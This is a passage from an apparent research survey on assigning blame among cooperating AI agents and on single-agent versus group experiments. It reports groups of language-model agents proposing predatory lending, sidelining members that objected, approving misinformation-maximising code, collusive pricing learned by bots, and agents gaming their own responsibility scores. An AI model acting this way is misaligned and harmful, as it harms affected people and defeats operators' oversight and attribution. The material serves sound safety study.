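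The verdict depends on which variables go into the model. A model that records only who threw and whether the bottle broke can't distinguish Suzy from Billy. It also needs a variable for whose rock hit. Similarly, an investigator whose model leaves out whether the scheduled job released anything will treat C and the job alike. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that one definition is the right one, and he judges definitions by how useful they are. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) arrives at twelve formal definitions and prefers a different one from Halpern and Pearl's.

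### Degrees of responsibility

These definitions only classify an act as a cause or not. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern add a degree of responsibility. An agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the agent's act. It is 0 if the act was not a cause.

If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every vote for the winner is critical, so k is 0 and each of those six voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote became critical, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In the server example, each agent has a degree of 1/2 if one command is enough and 1 if both are necessary. In the payment failure, A and B each have a degree of 1. C has a degree of 1/2, because someone would have had to cancel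 the scheduled job before C's release became critical.

The three degrees of responsibility in the payment failure add up to 2.5 rather than 1 because each measures how close an act was to being decisive, not its share of the harm. Du and Chen (2026) make the same point in *Audita* about their system, which applies this measure to signed records of the commands that agents and robots send one another. The system discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome and grades the rest. It then re-runs the incident without each supposed cause to check that the risk of harm falls.

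An agent could lower its degree of responsibility from 1 to 1/2 by getting another agent to send a redundant command. Triantafyllou and Singla (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, argue that a method should take into account an agent's ability to manipulate its own degree, as well as how many actual causes it took part in. Du and Chen show that a malicious agent can also turn a rule-following one into a genuine but-for cause of harm. They therefore treat an agent as culpable only if it also broke a rule that applied to it.

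Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which they define as the expected degree of responsibility given what the agent believed before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. Each has a degree of blame of 1/10, because each believed there was a one in ten chance that his own shot would kill. For legal purposes, what the agent should have believed may matter more. For a language-model agent, an investigator might start from what the agent had read in its transcript before acting.

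### The Shapley value

Sometimes an investigator needs shares that add up to the total effect, for example to divide a repair bill. The usual tool is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of cooperation among players in a game.

Suppose agent A's change to a service would cause a 2-hour outage by itself, agent B's change would do no harm by itself, and the two together cause a 10-hour outage. Without A's change there would have been no outage, so A's but-for effect is 10 hours. Without B's change the outage would have lasted 2 hours, so B's but-for effect is 8 hours. The two effects add up to 18 hours, although the outage lasted only 10.

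The Shapley value comes from adding the agents one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each one adds.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 2 | 8 |
| B first, then A | 10 | 0 |
| **Average** | **6** | **4** |

The shares are 6 and 4, which add up to 10. In general, if v(S) is the harm that a set of agents S would cause without the others, then the share of agent i in a group N of n agents is

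φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of agents that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of agents in S. The expression in the first pair of brackets is the fraction of orders in which exactly the agents in S come before i.

The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing an effect among agents that satisfies four conditions: the shares add up to the total effect; an agent that contributes nothing gets nothing; agents that contribute equally get equal shares; and an agent's share depends only on what it adds to each possible set of the other agents, and doesn't fall if those additions grow.

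The 6 and 4 depend on these conditions, which sound fair, as well as on the facts of the outage. A alone would have caused 2 hours and B alone none, so the other 8 hours came from their interaction. The Shapley value assigns 4 of those hours to each agent because both were equally necessary for them. A rule that assigned the interaction to whichever agent acted last would give A 2 hours and B 8 if B acted last, or A all 10 if A did. A rule that divided the total in proportion to the harm each agent would cause alone would also assign all 10 hours to A. An investigator with complete knowledge of the system could defend any of these rules, since dividing the 8 hours is a matter of convention. A report could keep to the facts by listing 2 hours for A, none for B and 8 for the pair.

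Some researchers weight the orders to reflect which event came first. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026), which separates a financial agent's bad decisions from faults in its infrastructure, rejects this variant because earlier work found that it gives counter-intuitive results outside a restricted class of models.

The next table compares the three measures. In its first two rows, the total harm is 1.

| Case | But-for effect (A, B) | Degree of responsibility (A, B) | Shapley share (A, B) |
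|---|---|---|---|
| Either command shuts down the server | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Only both commands together shut it down | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |
| A alone 2 hours, B alone 0, both 10 | 10, 8 | depends on the outcome | 6, 4 |

The degree of responsibility for the outage depends on how the investigator describes the outcome. If the outcome is that the outage lasted ten hours, both agents have degree 1. If the outcome is that an outage occurred at all, A has degree 1 and B has degree 0.

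The two agents' Shapley shares of the outage are the same whether either command alone is enough to cause it or both are necessary. To prevent the outage, the operator has to stop both agents in the first case but only one, either one, in the second. Shapley shares may be suitable for dividing a bill, but an operator can't use them to decide which agents to restrain.

Shapley shares can differ between agents that have the same degree of responsibility. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an example with three players, in which players 1 and 3 together are responsible, and so are players 2 and 3. Each player belongs to a responsible pair, so each has a degree of 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both pairs. If we assign a value of 1 to every set of players that contains one of those pairs and 0 to every other set, the Shapley shares are 2/3 for player 3 and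 1/6 for each of the others.

An exact calculation requires the outcome for every possible set of agents, and n agents form 2ⁿ sets. Ten agents form 1,024 sets, and for 1,200 agents the number of sets has 362 digits. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining the behaviour of groups, samples sets at random instead. The investigator also has to decide what replaces an agent missing from a set. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) replaces the agent's actions with actions from a baseline policy, a rule for what the agent would otherwise have done. In the outage example, A's share would be smaller if the baseline were another risky change rather than no change.

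### Credit assignment in multi-agent learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning face the credit assignment problem, mentioned earlier, when they train a team of agents on a single shared reward. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer's solution was to give each agent its own reward, based on the difference that it made. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, they describe a version called the wonderful life utility, which compares the actual result with roughly what would have happened if the agent had never existed. Researchers now usually call this family of measures difference rewards. If r is the team's reward, s the state of the environment, aᵢ the action of agent i and a₋ᵢ the actions of the others, the difference reward is

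Dᵢ = r(s, (a₋ᵢ, aᵢ)) − r(s, (a₋ᵢ, cᵢ))

where cᵢ is a default action, such as doing nothing. Anything agent i does to raise Dᵢ also raises the team's reward, because agent i's own choice doesn't affect the second term. Subtracting that term also removes much of the variation that the other agents cause, so the agent learns from a clearer signal.

A difference reward is a but-for effect. If harm counts as negative reward and the default is doing nothing, A and B in the outage example would receive −10 and −8. The double counting doesn't matter much in training, because each agent only has to learn which of its actions make the result better or worse.

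Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, pointed out two practical difficulties. Calculating the second term usually takes extra simulations, and it is often unclear what the default action should be. Their method, COMA, trains a single model, called a critic, to predict the team's future reward from the state and everyone's actions. The critic uses information about the whole team during training, and the agents act without it afterwards. COMA compares the agent's action with the average of everything the agent might have done in its place:

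Advᵢ = Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, aᵢ)) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ | τᵢ) · Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, a′ᵢ))

Q is the critic's prediction, and the sum runs over every action a′ᵢ open to agent i. The term πᵢ(a′ᵢ | τᵢ) is the probability that agent i takes that action given its history τᵢ. The sum, called the counterfactual baseline, keeps the other agents' current actions fixed, and Q includes whatever the team is likely to do afterwards. In tests on controlling groups of units in the video game StarCraft, COMA significantly improved average performance over other methods of the same type.

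COMA's numbers suit training better than investigation. Suppose A was equally likely to make its change or do nothing, and B made its own change. The baseline is ½ × (−10) + ½ × 0 = −5, so A's advantage is −10 − (−5) = −5. If A makes that change 90% of the time, the baseline is −9 and the advantage is only −1. An investigator who used the advantage to measure blame would therefore blame an agent less the more habitually it took the harmful action. Like the but-for test, COMA also has trouble with redundant causes. When either of two agents is enough to cause a harm and both act, each has an advantage of zero and learns nothing from that occasion, though they can still learn when only one of them acts.

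### Teams of language models

A language model's action is often a whole message, so there are too many possible actions to sum over, as COMA does. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, describes several alternatives. In one, a language model reads the agents' conversation and assesses each agent's contribution. In another, a language model writes a program that calculates the credit. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) estimates the Shapley value from a sample of the possible sets of agents. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes full Shapley calculations as often requiring too much computation for long text and builds comparisons that require less.

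Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, stay closer to COMA's original comparison but run the alternatives instead of predicting their value. Their method, C3, returns the team to the moment before a message and samples several messages the same agent might have written. It then continues the run to the end from each alternative, usually more than once, and compares their average results.

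The main test of C3 used two agents, one that planned a solution and one that wrote it. With four continuations of each alternative, C3's ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference ranking based on sixteen continuations of each. Two such reference rankings had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the best achievable score. A critic trained on the same runs reached only 0.29. This is good evidence that re-running a team, where that is possible, works better than prediction, though the model was small and the agents communicated only through recorded text.

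Chen and colleagues also explain that deleting an agent, such as a planner, measures the value of having a planner, whereas an investigator of a particular failure usually wants to know whether a different plan would have helped. With the planner removed, the writer receives an empty plan, which it might never see in ordinary use.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes how re-running can also make an irrelevant step look important. Suppose a run fails, and its first step had no effect on the result, while its last step was a coin toss that decided it. If an investigator repeats everything from the first step, the run succeeds half the time, because the coin is tossed again. The first step then looks exactly as important as the last. The paper's rule is to choose the latest step at which a fresh decision still changes the chance of failure, which here is the coin toss.

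*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), another survey, notes a further limit of C3, which is that it needs more computation as runs get longer and contain more messages. For example, if only eight re-runs are available for five messages, each message gets fewer than two on average, too few to compare alternatives.

### Effects that pass through other agents

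An action can cause or prevent harm entirely through how other agents respond to it. Suppose agent A had posted a warning after shortening the time limit in the payment service. The warning would not have changed the service, but agent B might have read it and kept the retry code, and then nearly all the payments would have gone through. If A had left the time limit alone instead, the payments would have gone through without any response from B.

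Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, measure the part of an effect that passes through chosen agents. The calculation uses three versions of events. For the warning, they are:

1. A posts the warning, and everyone responds naturally. B keeps the retry code.
2. A posts nothing, as really happened. B deletes the code.
3. A posts nothing, but B does what it did in version 1 and keeps the code. Every other agent acts as in version 2.

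The effect through B is the difference in outcome between versions 3 and 2. The payments go through in version 3 and fail in version 2, so the warning's whole effect passes through B.

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the measure on a simulator of sepsis treatment, in which an AI recommends treatments and a clinician can override them. For treatments that failed, they identified alternative actions that would probably have saved the patient. In one setting where the clinician trusted the AI fairly strongly, nearly 40% of the AI's alternative actions would have raised the chance of success by more than 75 percentage points through the clinician's responses alone. In those cases, judging the AI by the total effect of its recommendations would mostly measure how the clinician reacted.

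The effects through separate agents don't generally add up to their joint effect. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) found gaps of up to 95% between the effect through the clinician and the AI together and the sum of their separate effects in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. They therefore divide the joint effect using the Shapley value, which makes the shares add up by the same convention as before.

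In Triantafyllou and colleagues' main example, a clinician accepted the AI's recommendation at step 10 and the treatment failed. Overriding the recommendation would have given an 82% chance of success. About 54% of the effect of overriding it passed through changes in the patient's condition, and about 46% through the later responses of the clinician and the AI. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician who had never worked with this AI might not be expected to foresee its responses. Leaving out the AI's part would give the clinician 73.5% of the blame for the decision instead of all of it.

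The methods differ in how they treat other agents' responses. An investigator who applies Halpern's 2015 definition may keep other agents' actions as they actually were. *HANSARD* lets every agent outside the stopped group respond and compensate. Either choice can be reasonable, but investigators should say which one they used to calculate a figure.

### What each measure needs, and when records are not enough

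All of these measures need information that a log of events doesn't contain.

| Measure | What the investigator needs besides the record |
|---|---|
| But-for test | The outcome if one act had been different |
| Actual cause and degree of responsibility | A causal model of how the variables affect one another |
| Shapley value | The outcome for each set of agents, and a replacement for each missing agent |
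| Difference reward | A simulator or a model of the reward, and a default action |
| COMA | A trained critic, and the agent's own action probabilities |
| C3 | The ability to restore and re-run the whole system |
| Agent-specific effects | Every agent's policy, how the environment responds, and an assumption about chance |

The policies are particularly hard to know when the agents have different owners. An investigator may be unable to run another company's agent, and the company may have updated or withdrawn the model since the incident. Triantafyllou and colleagues tested how much errors in the estimated policies matter, using a simulation with six agents and a known correct answer. Small errors reduced accuracy only slightly, particularly when the true effect was small.

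When chance affects outcomes, it can be impossible to tell whether an agent's choice caused a failure. Suppose an agent can deploy a change by a fast method or a slow one, and each fails half the time. Heavy network traffic might ruin half of all deployments, whichever method the agent uses. Or it might ruin only fast deployments, while quiet periods ruin only slow ones. If nobody records the traffic, neither logs nor experiments can distinguish these explanations, because each method fails half the time under both.

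When an agent chooses a fast deployment over a slow one and it fails in heavy traffic, the failure alone doesn't show whether the choice mattered. If heavy traffic ruins both methods, the slow deployment would have failed too, and the choice made no difference. If it ruins only fast deployments, the slow one would have worked, and the choice was decisive. Statisticians call the answer "not identified" when the data can't distinguish such cases. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that agent-specific effects have this problem in general.

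They get an answer by assuming what they call noise monotonicity, which roughly means that outcomes have a ranking and that luck which is better for one action is never worse for another. Suppose the fast method fails 50% of the time and the slow one 20%. On this assumption, the slow method would have rescued 60% of failed fast deployments. Without it, the data are consistent with any figure from 60% to 100%. An investigator can't test the assumption from records, because a model that satisfies it can reproduce any observed pattern of behaviour. In the simulation with six agents, assuming the wrong ranking sometimes produced large errors. An investigator who can't justify the assumption can still report the range.

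In software, unlike in medicine, an investigator can change one action and replay everything else exactly if the operator saved the random numbers behind the original run. Du and Chen require fixed model weights, a server that always gives the same output for the same input, and a repeatable environment. With models that companies run on their own servers, an investigator can usually only repeat the run many times and estimate how much the risk changes. C3 also gives this kind of average. An average is what training needs, but it doesn't establish what would have happened in the particular run that failed.

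A replay is also only as complete as its record. Chen and colleagues accept a replay if the trace contains everything that affects what follows, or if any missing part is purely random and the replay can sample it again. They offer no guarantee if something else influenced the agents, such as the state of an outside website. Du and Chen likewise assume that agents influence one another only through recorded messages. If A changed B's behaviour through an unrecorded file in a shared folder, their method could find A not responsible for an effect that A helped to cause.

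## Experiments that give the same task to one agent and to a group

Experiments that compare one agent with a group matter mostly for containment, because they test whether an operator can predict how several agents will act together after examining only one.

### A consultancy and a software team

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, ran 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicts with avoiding harm. Their "AI organizations" are groups of agents with different roles that communicate and share a goal. Five of the eight authors work at Anthropic, and the main results are for its model Claude Opus 4.1.

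Ten of the tasks take place in a consultancy. A client sends a request, and a group of managers, specialists and interns discuss it by email until one of them, the communication director, writes a proposal. The single agent gets the same request, a list of the roles, and an instruction to imagine the consultants' discussion before writing. Each scenario comes from an enforcement action by a different US federal agency. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% in 18 months. It mentions that its most profitable customers are often lower-income households and members of certain minority communities, who refinance repeatedly and pay late fees. This scenario is based on the case against Countrywide Financial, which paid $335 million to settle allegations of discriminatory lending.

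In the other two tasks, a project manager agent divides a programming job among coding agents, which work in a shared codebase and ask one another to approve their changes. One program recommends 50 news articles and should attract as many views as possible while avoiding misinformation. Shen and colleagues gave the false articles more views on average. The other program decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

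Seven language models from different developers graded the consultancy's proposals on two rubrics, each scored from 1 to 7. One was a business rubric drawn from consulting competitions, and the other was drawn from Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic specifies how its models should behave. Shen and colleagues call the score on the second rubric an ethics score, but they use it to measure adherence to the constitution and don't claim it settles what is ethical. The researchers didn't need graders for the software tasks, because they could run the finished programs on new data and measure the views, false articles, costs and missed sepsis cases.

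On the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than groups for ethics. Single agents refused more often, and refusals score close to the maximum. Excluding refusals reduced the gap by about 22%, to 2.27 points. The groups did much better on the business rubric. In the bank scenario, Shen and colleagues report rescaled scores, from 0 to 1, of 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics from the single agent, against 0.8 and 0.35 from the group. A single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed a financial health programme instead. A group proposed finding customers through low-income postcodes and offering them loans with repeated refinancing, and added a plan for documenting the business reasons in case regulators asked.

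### Why the groups scored lower

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and found two main causes. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, did them without considering the whole request, and groups worked around members that objected. When an agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on, so the agent that wrote the proposal heard mostly from those that had cooperated. In Drexler's terms, a harmful plan is easier to carry out if it can succeed even when some actors refuse, as it could in the consultancy. Agents that did see a problem often added a caveat to a colleague's suggestion instead of rejecting it.

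In one run of the news task, the goal in the team's documentation was to minimise misinformation, but a different agent had written ranking code that put articles with high misinformation scores first. False articles made up 88% of the team's recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent. The task had set a limit of 5%, so both failed. In another run, a coding agent that had written a well-balanced ranking method approved another agent's code that maximised misinformation. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and didn't check whether the new code conflicted with their own.

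The first of these runs looks more like a bug than a decision to trade accuracy for views. An operator would have to deal with the same recommendations either way, but clearer specifications might prevent a bug while doing little about a group that ignores objections. The causes were also inferred from reading transcripts. A direct test would be to give every agent the whole request and check whether the gap closed.

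Shen and colleagues list mitigation experiments among their contributions and say that simple review did not close the gap, but they describe no separate trial of a mitigation. Their evidence is that the software team already used peer approval, which missed serious problems, and that reorganising the consultancy barely helped. They sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents in hierarchies, flat groups and other arrangements. The ethics score depended mainly on the proportion of agents that the researchers had told to ignore ethics. They leave agents that would monitor the others to future work.

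### How far the result extends

On two of the three kinds of task, the gap between groups and single agents was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.5 than for Opus 4.1, which was released three months earlier. The table gives the groups' ethics score minus the single agents' score, with both scored from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 |
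| News recommendations | −0.14 | no significant change |

Shen and colleagues suspect that extra safety training for agent work explains the improvement, but they could not check this. Claude Sonnet 4 had a gap about as large as Opus 4.1's, but the two OpenAI models did not. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both as a single agent and in groups, and groups of GPT-5-mini often failed even to format their emails correctly. OpenAI did not train its models on Claude's constitution, so a low score for GPT-4.1 means something different from a low score for Claude.

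Language models graded the consultancy proposals, so as a check, Shen and colleagues hired people to rate 74 of the proposals without knowing whether a group or a single agent had written them. The raters had to judge what would happen if the client followed the proposal, so that cautious wording would earn no credit. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents 0.72 and groups 0.38, while the model graders gave 0.85 and 0.42 to the same proposals. Removing the refusals hardly changed the human scores. The raters were not ethics specialists and only one person rated each proposal, but their ratings make it unlikely that the gap is an artifact of model grading.

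The business rubric calls for more caution because it marks down a proposal for "pivoting to a different, easier, or more generic or ethical problem", which single agents tended to do. Part of the trade-off between the two scores is therefore built into the scoring.

Shen and colleagues also chose scenarios in which profit and harm conflict, so the size of the gap doesn't measure how often a group would behave worse on ordinary work. They write in their abstract that alignment "does not compose by default", which is rather strong given how little of the consultancy gap remained with Opus 4.5. The experiment does establish that a model can follow its specification when it works alone and depart from it much further in a group, even with no adversary involved, so an operator can't rely on a single-agent test to rule that out.

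### Searching for software flaws

A single-agent test can also underestimate what a group can do. In August 2026, Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were valid and new. Anthropic compared this group with its simpler method, in which independent agents each search an assigned part of the code.

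With Claude Mythos Preview as the model, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The group therefore used about 100,000 tokens per flaw, and the independent agents about 310,000. But roughly half of the group's flaws were outside the core code, to which the independent agents had been confined. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw within the core code.

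Two factors therefore explain most of the difference between 266 and 21. The group used about four times as many tokens, and its freedom to search elsewhere roughly doubled its count. Together, these account for about an eightfold difference, while the actual difference was nearly thirteenfold. The rest could be a benefit of working together, or it could come from error in the rough estimate of how many flaws were in the core code.

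Only 12 flaws were on both lists, out of a possible 21, partly because the lists differed in length. Still, the group missed 9 flaws that the independent agents found, and it found 254 that they did not. Anthropic reports that agents in the group built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. It predicts that such coordination will eventually outperform uncoordinated searching, but the comparison within the core code does not yet show that.

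The Cooperative AI Foundation warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group may have dangerous capabilities that none of its members has. The flaw search is weak evidence for that claim, because a single agent with a larger budget and no assigned area might have found many of the same flaws. But it is good evidence that single-agent tests can underestimate what a group will find. An evaluator who assumed Mythos Preview could find only 21 flaws would have underestimated the group that Anthropic set up with a forum and a common prompt by a factor of more than twelve. To estimate what a group can do, evaluators need to test single agents with the budget and freedom of movement that the group will have, and then test the group as well.

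### Building software together

Anthropic also tested a task in which agents can't ignore one another's mistakes, as they mostly can when looking for flaws. It asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours, with a forum and a shared code repository. Some groups were told only to form teams, some were given a list of teams to form, and some had a chief executive agent that assigned the work. The games were poor in all three cases, and the instructions made little difference.

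The choice of model again made a large difference. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which someone has to accept before the change becomes part of the shared code. In groups of 80, agents on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but completed few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. For these two models, the proportion of accepted changes fell steeply as groups grew. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only agents on Sonnet 5 worked on shared files and still got most of their changes accepted.

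Anthropic doesn't report a run in which a single agent built the same game, so this experiment can't show whether the group did better or worse than one agent would have. It does suggest that attribution will get harder as models get better at working on the same files. When each agent keeps to its own files, an investigator can tell which agent wrote a piece of code by which file it is in. Once that no longer works, investigators will depend more on the repository's record of each change.

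### When one member knows something the others don't

Psychologists use "hidden profile" tasks to study how groups share information. Every member knows some facts that favour a wrong choice, but each fact that favours the right one is known to only one member. The group can succeed only if members mention what they alone know and the others take it seriously.

Anthropic gave tasks of this kind to groups of four agents, with 400 trials for each model. The groups chose between two options in situations such as hiring or buying property. Groups of Mythos 5 voted for the right option in about 85% of trials, while groups of every other model did so in 17% to 36%. A group that decided by a single coin toss would be right half the time. A single agent that received all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could handle the reasoning but lost information in discussion.

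This is a drawback of Drexler's recommendation to restrict what each component knows. The restriction makes collusion harder, but a group that must combine its members' information to decide something may decide badly. It also helps explain the consultancy result. An agent that notices a legal problem in a profitable plan is much like a group member who knows a fact the others don't, and it has to persuade colleagues whose information all favors the plan.

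A group of agents can do worse than its most expert member even when it knows who that member is. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave teams of four agents ranking exercises from organisational psychology. In one, survivors of a crash on the Moon have to rank 15 items by usefulness, and the correct answer is NASA's own ranking. The researchers gave one agent the expert's reasoning and let the team discuss the problem for four rounds. The team's ranking had 79% more error than the expert agent's own, and 82% more when the researchers told the team who the expert was. Earlier research cited in the paper found that human teams generally perform as well as their expert once they know who it is.

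In the transcripts, non-experts proposed compromises between the expert's ranking and their own. Teams that compromised more did worse, and teams that deferred to the expert did better. The loss also grew as teams went from two agents to four to eight. Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable causes this, though they did not test versions without such training. These exercises used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which are small and now old.

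Compromise within a group can help contain a saboteur. When Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the team's result was only slightly worse. Averaging members' views reduces a saboteur's influence in the same way that it reduces an expert's. It might also reduce the influence of a member that objects to a harmful plan, although the study didn't test that.

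Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of different models, including more recent ones, on five standard sets of test questions. They report that the teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of an ideal team that gives the right answer whenever at least one member has it. This is a much higher standard than matching the best member. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Questions | Best single model | Team | Team told who was expert on each question | At least one member correct |
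|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

The teams scored within two points of the best single model on four of the five sets, a difference too small to interpret with only 100 questions in each. They clearly failed to match their best member only on the mathematics set. The 41.1% figure also comes from teams that did not know who the expert was. Teams that did know beat the best single model on four sets, but no one could give a real team that information without first knowing which members would answer correctly. The claim that teams hold experts back is therefore well supported for the ranking exercises but much weaker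 for the test questions.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A group usually makes many more model calls than a single agent, so if the group does better, the extra computation may be the reason. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) illustrates this with an earlier study of debate, in which agents answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. Across 14 combinations of model and test, a debate among five agents averaged 71.5%, compared with 67.0% for a single run, but a majority vote among five separate answers, with no discussion, averaged 74.7%.

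The vote was also far cheaper. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, each reading the others' latest answers, and let r be the fraction of a single answer's total tokens that belongs to the answer rather than to the question. The debate then uses as many tokens as

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate answers. For five agents, two rounds and an answer as long as the question, k is 10 + 20 × ½ = 20. Debate therefore lost to a vote that used about a quarter of its tokens. In an audit of nine studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons in which a group beat a single run and for which there was also a result from repeated sampling. In 53 of them, the group's advantage disappeared against the repeated samples.

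He proposes a rule for reading such results. Researchers can conclude that communication helped only if the group beats agents that did not communicate and used at least as many resources. They can conclude that it did not help only if agents that did not communicate did at least as well with no more resources. The resources include thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of separate answers and calls to outside tools. No experiment can equalise all six, so before researchers see the results, they should say which ones they will match.

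Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared one agent with five group designs that had the same budget of thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on intermediate reasoning. They used models from three families. The questions required finding several facts in sequence, such as who directed a particular film and then where that director was born. The single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except 100 tokens, which is too small for useful reasoning. At 500 tokens, it averaged 39.0% and debate, one of the group designs, averaged 38.0%.

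They also explain why a single agent should have an advantage. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that members of a group write after reading C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages based on C can't reveal more about the answer than C does, because an agent with C could write the same messages itself and answer from them. This assumes that the agent uses everything it reads equally well. Real models lose track of details in long or cluttered texts, and a group that divides the reading may then do better. The argument also stops applying when members of a group have information that the single agent lacks. A hidden-profile task is a partial exception for practical reasons, since its members have extra information but often fail to use it.

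An experiment that gives a single agent and a group the same reasoning budget may still compare unequal amounts of reasoning. Tran and Kiela found that Google's Gemini models often produced much less visible reasoning than the budget allowed when working as single agents, while groups produced more because they made several calls.

The table shows what the comparisons in this section held fixed.

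| Comparison | Model | Computation | Information | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Same | No match reported | Same request, divided among roles in the group | Not tested separately |
| Anthropic, flaw search | Same | Unequal, but reported per flaw | Only the group had a forum | Only the group could search outside assigned code |
| Anthropic, hidden profile | Same | No match reported | Same facts in total, split among four agents | Not relevant |
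| Pappu and colleagues, test questions | Mixed team against its own members | No match reported | Same questions | Not relevant |
| Tran and Kiela | Same | Equal budgets for thinking tokens | Same questions | Not relevant |

The comparison that most closely matched computation between the single agent and the group measured only correct answers. The study that measured harmful proposals did not report matching computation, so more computation might explain some of the consultancy gap. Repeated attempts alone probably don't explain the gap in the bank scenario, where Shen and colleagues ran each design 15 times and the two sets of results hardly overlapped. But a single agent might have produced a proposal closer to the group's if it had spent as long on it as the whole group did.

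None of these experiments varied only the agents' permissions, although permissions matter more for containment than any other item in the table. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's list counts tool calls but not what the tools can change. In the payroll example, a fair test would first give one agent access to both the salary records and the email account, then split that access between two agents with the same model, instructions and token budget. A second test would also add new permissions when it added the second agent, as companies often do. The difference between the tests would show how much of the risk comes from having several agents and how much from giving them more access.

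## Experiments on collusion, conflict and imitation between agents

The experiments described so far mostly measured what a group produced. Others placed several agents in a market, a team or a dispute to examine how they affect one another. Pricing is the best-studied case because researchers can compare the agents' prices with the price that, according to economics, independent sellers would charge.

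### How sellers can keep prices high without an agreement

In the Bertrand game, sellers set their prices at the same time and customers buy from whoever is cheapest. Suppose two sellers can each buy a product for 10, and 100 customers a day will pay up to 20 for it. If both charge 20, each sells to 50 customers and earns 500. A seller that cuts its price to 19 gets all 100 customers and earns 900. The other then does better by charging 18, and the cuts continue until the price is close to 10 and neither seller earns much.

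When the same sellers compete every day, a price cut can lose a seller more than it gains. If each seller responds to a cut by charging 10 for a while, the seller that made the cut gains 400 on the first day and loses 500 on each day of punishment. Even one day of punishment makes the cut unprofitable, unless the seller cares much less about tomorrow's profit than about today's. Two sellers can keep the price at 20 in this way without discussing it. This is harder with more sellers. Eight sellers earn only 125 each at a price of 20, so a seller that cuts to 19 gains 775, and the punishment has to last seven days to outweigh that.

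*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning programs would learn to collude on their own. The programs used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation and updates its estimates after every round. They could not communicate, but they consistently learned to charge supracompetitive prices, which are higher than sellers would choose if they competed only once. After a price cut, the programs punished it for a limited period and then gradually returned to high prices. The result held when sellers had different costs, when demand was uneven and when the number of sellers changed.

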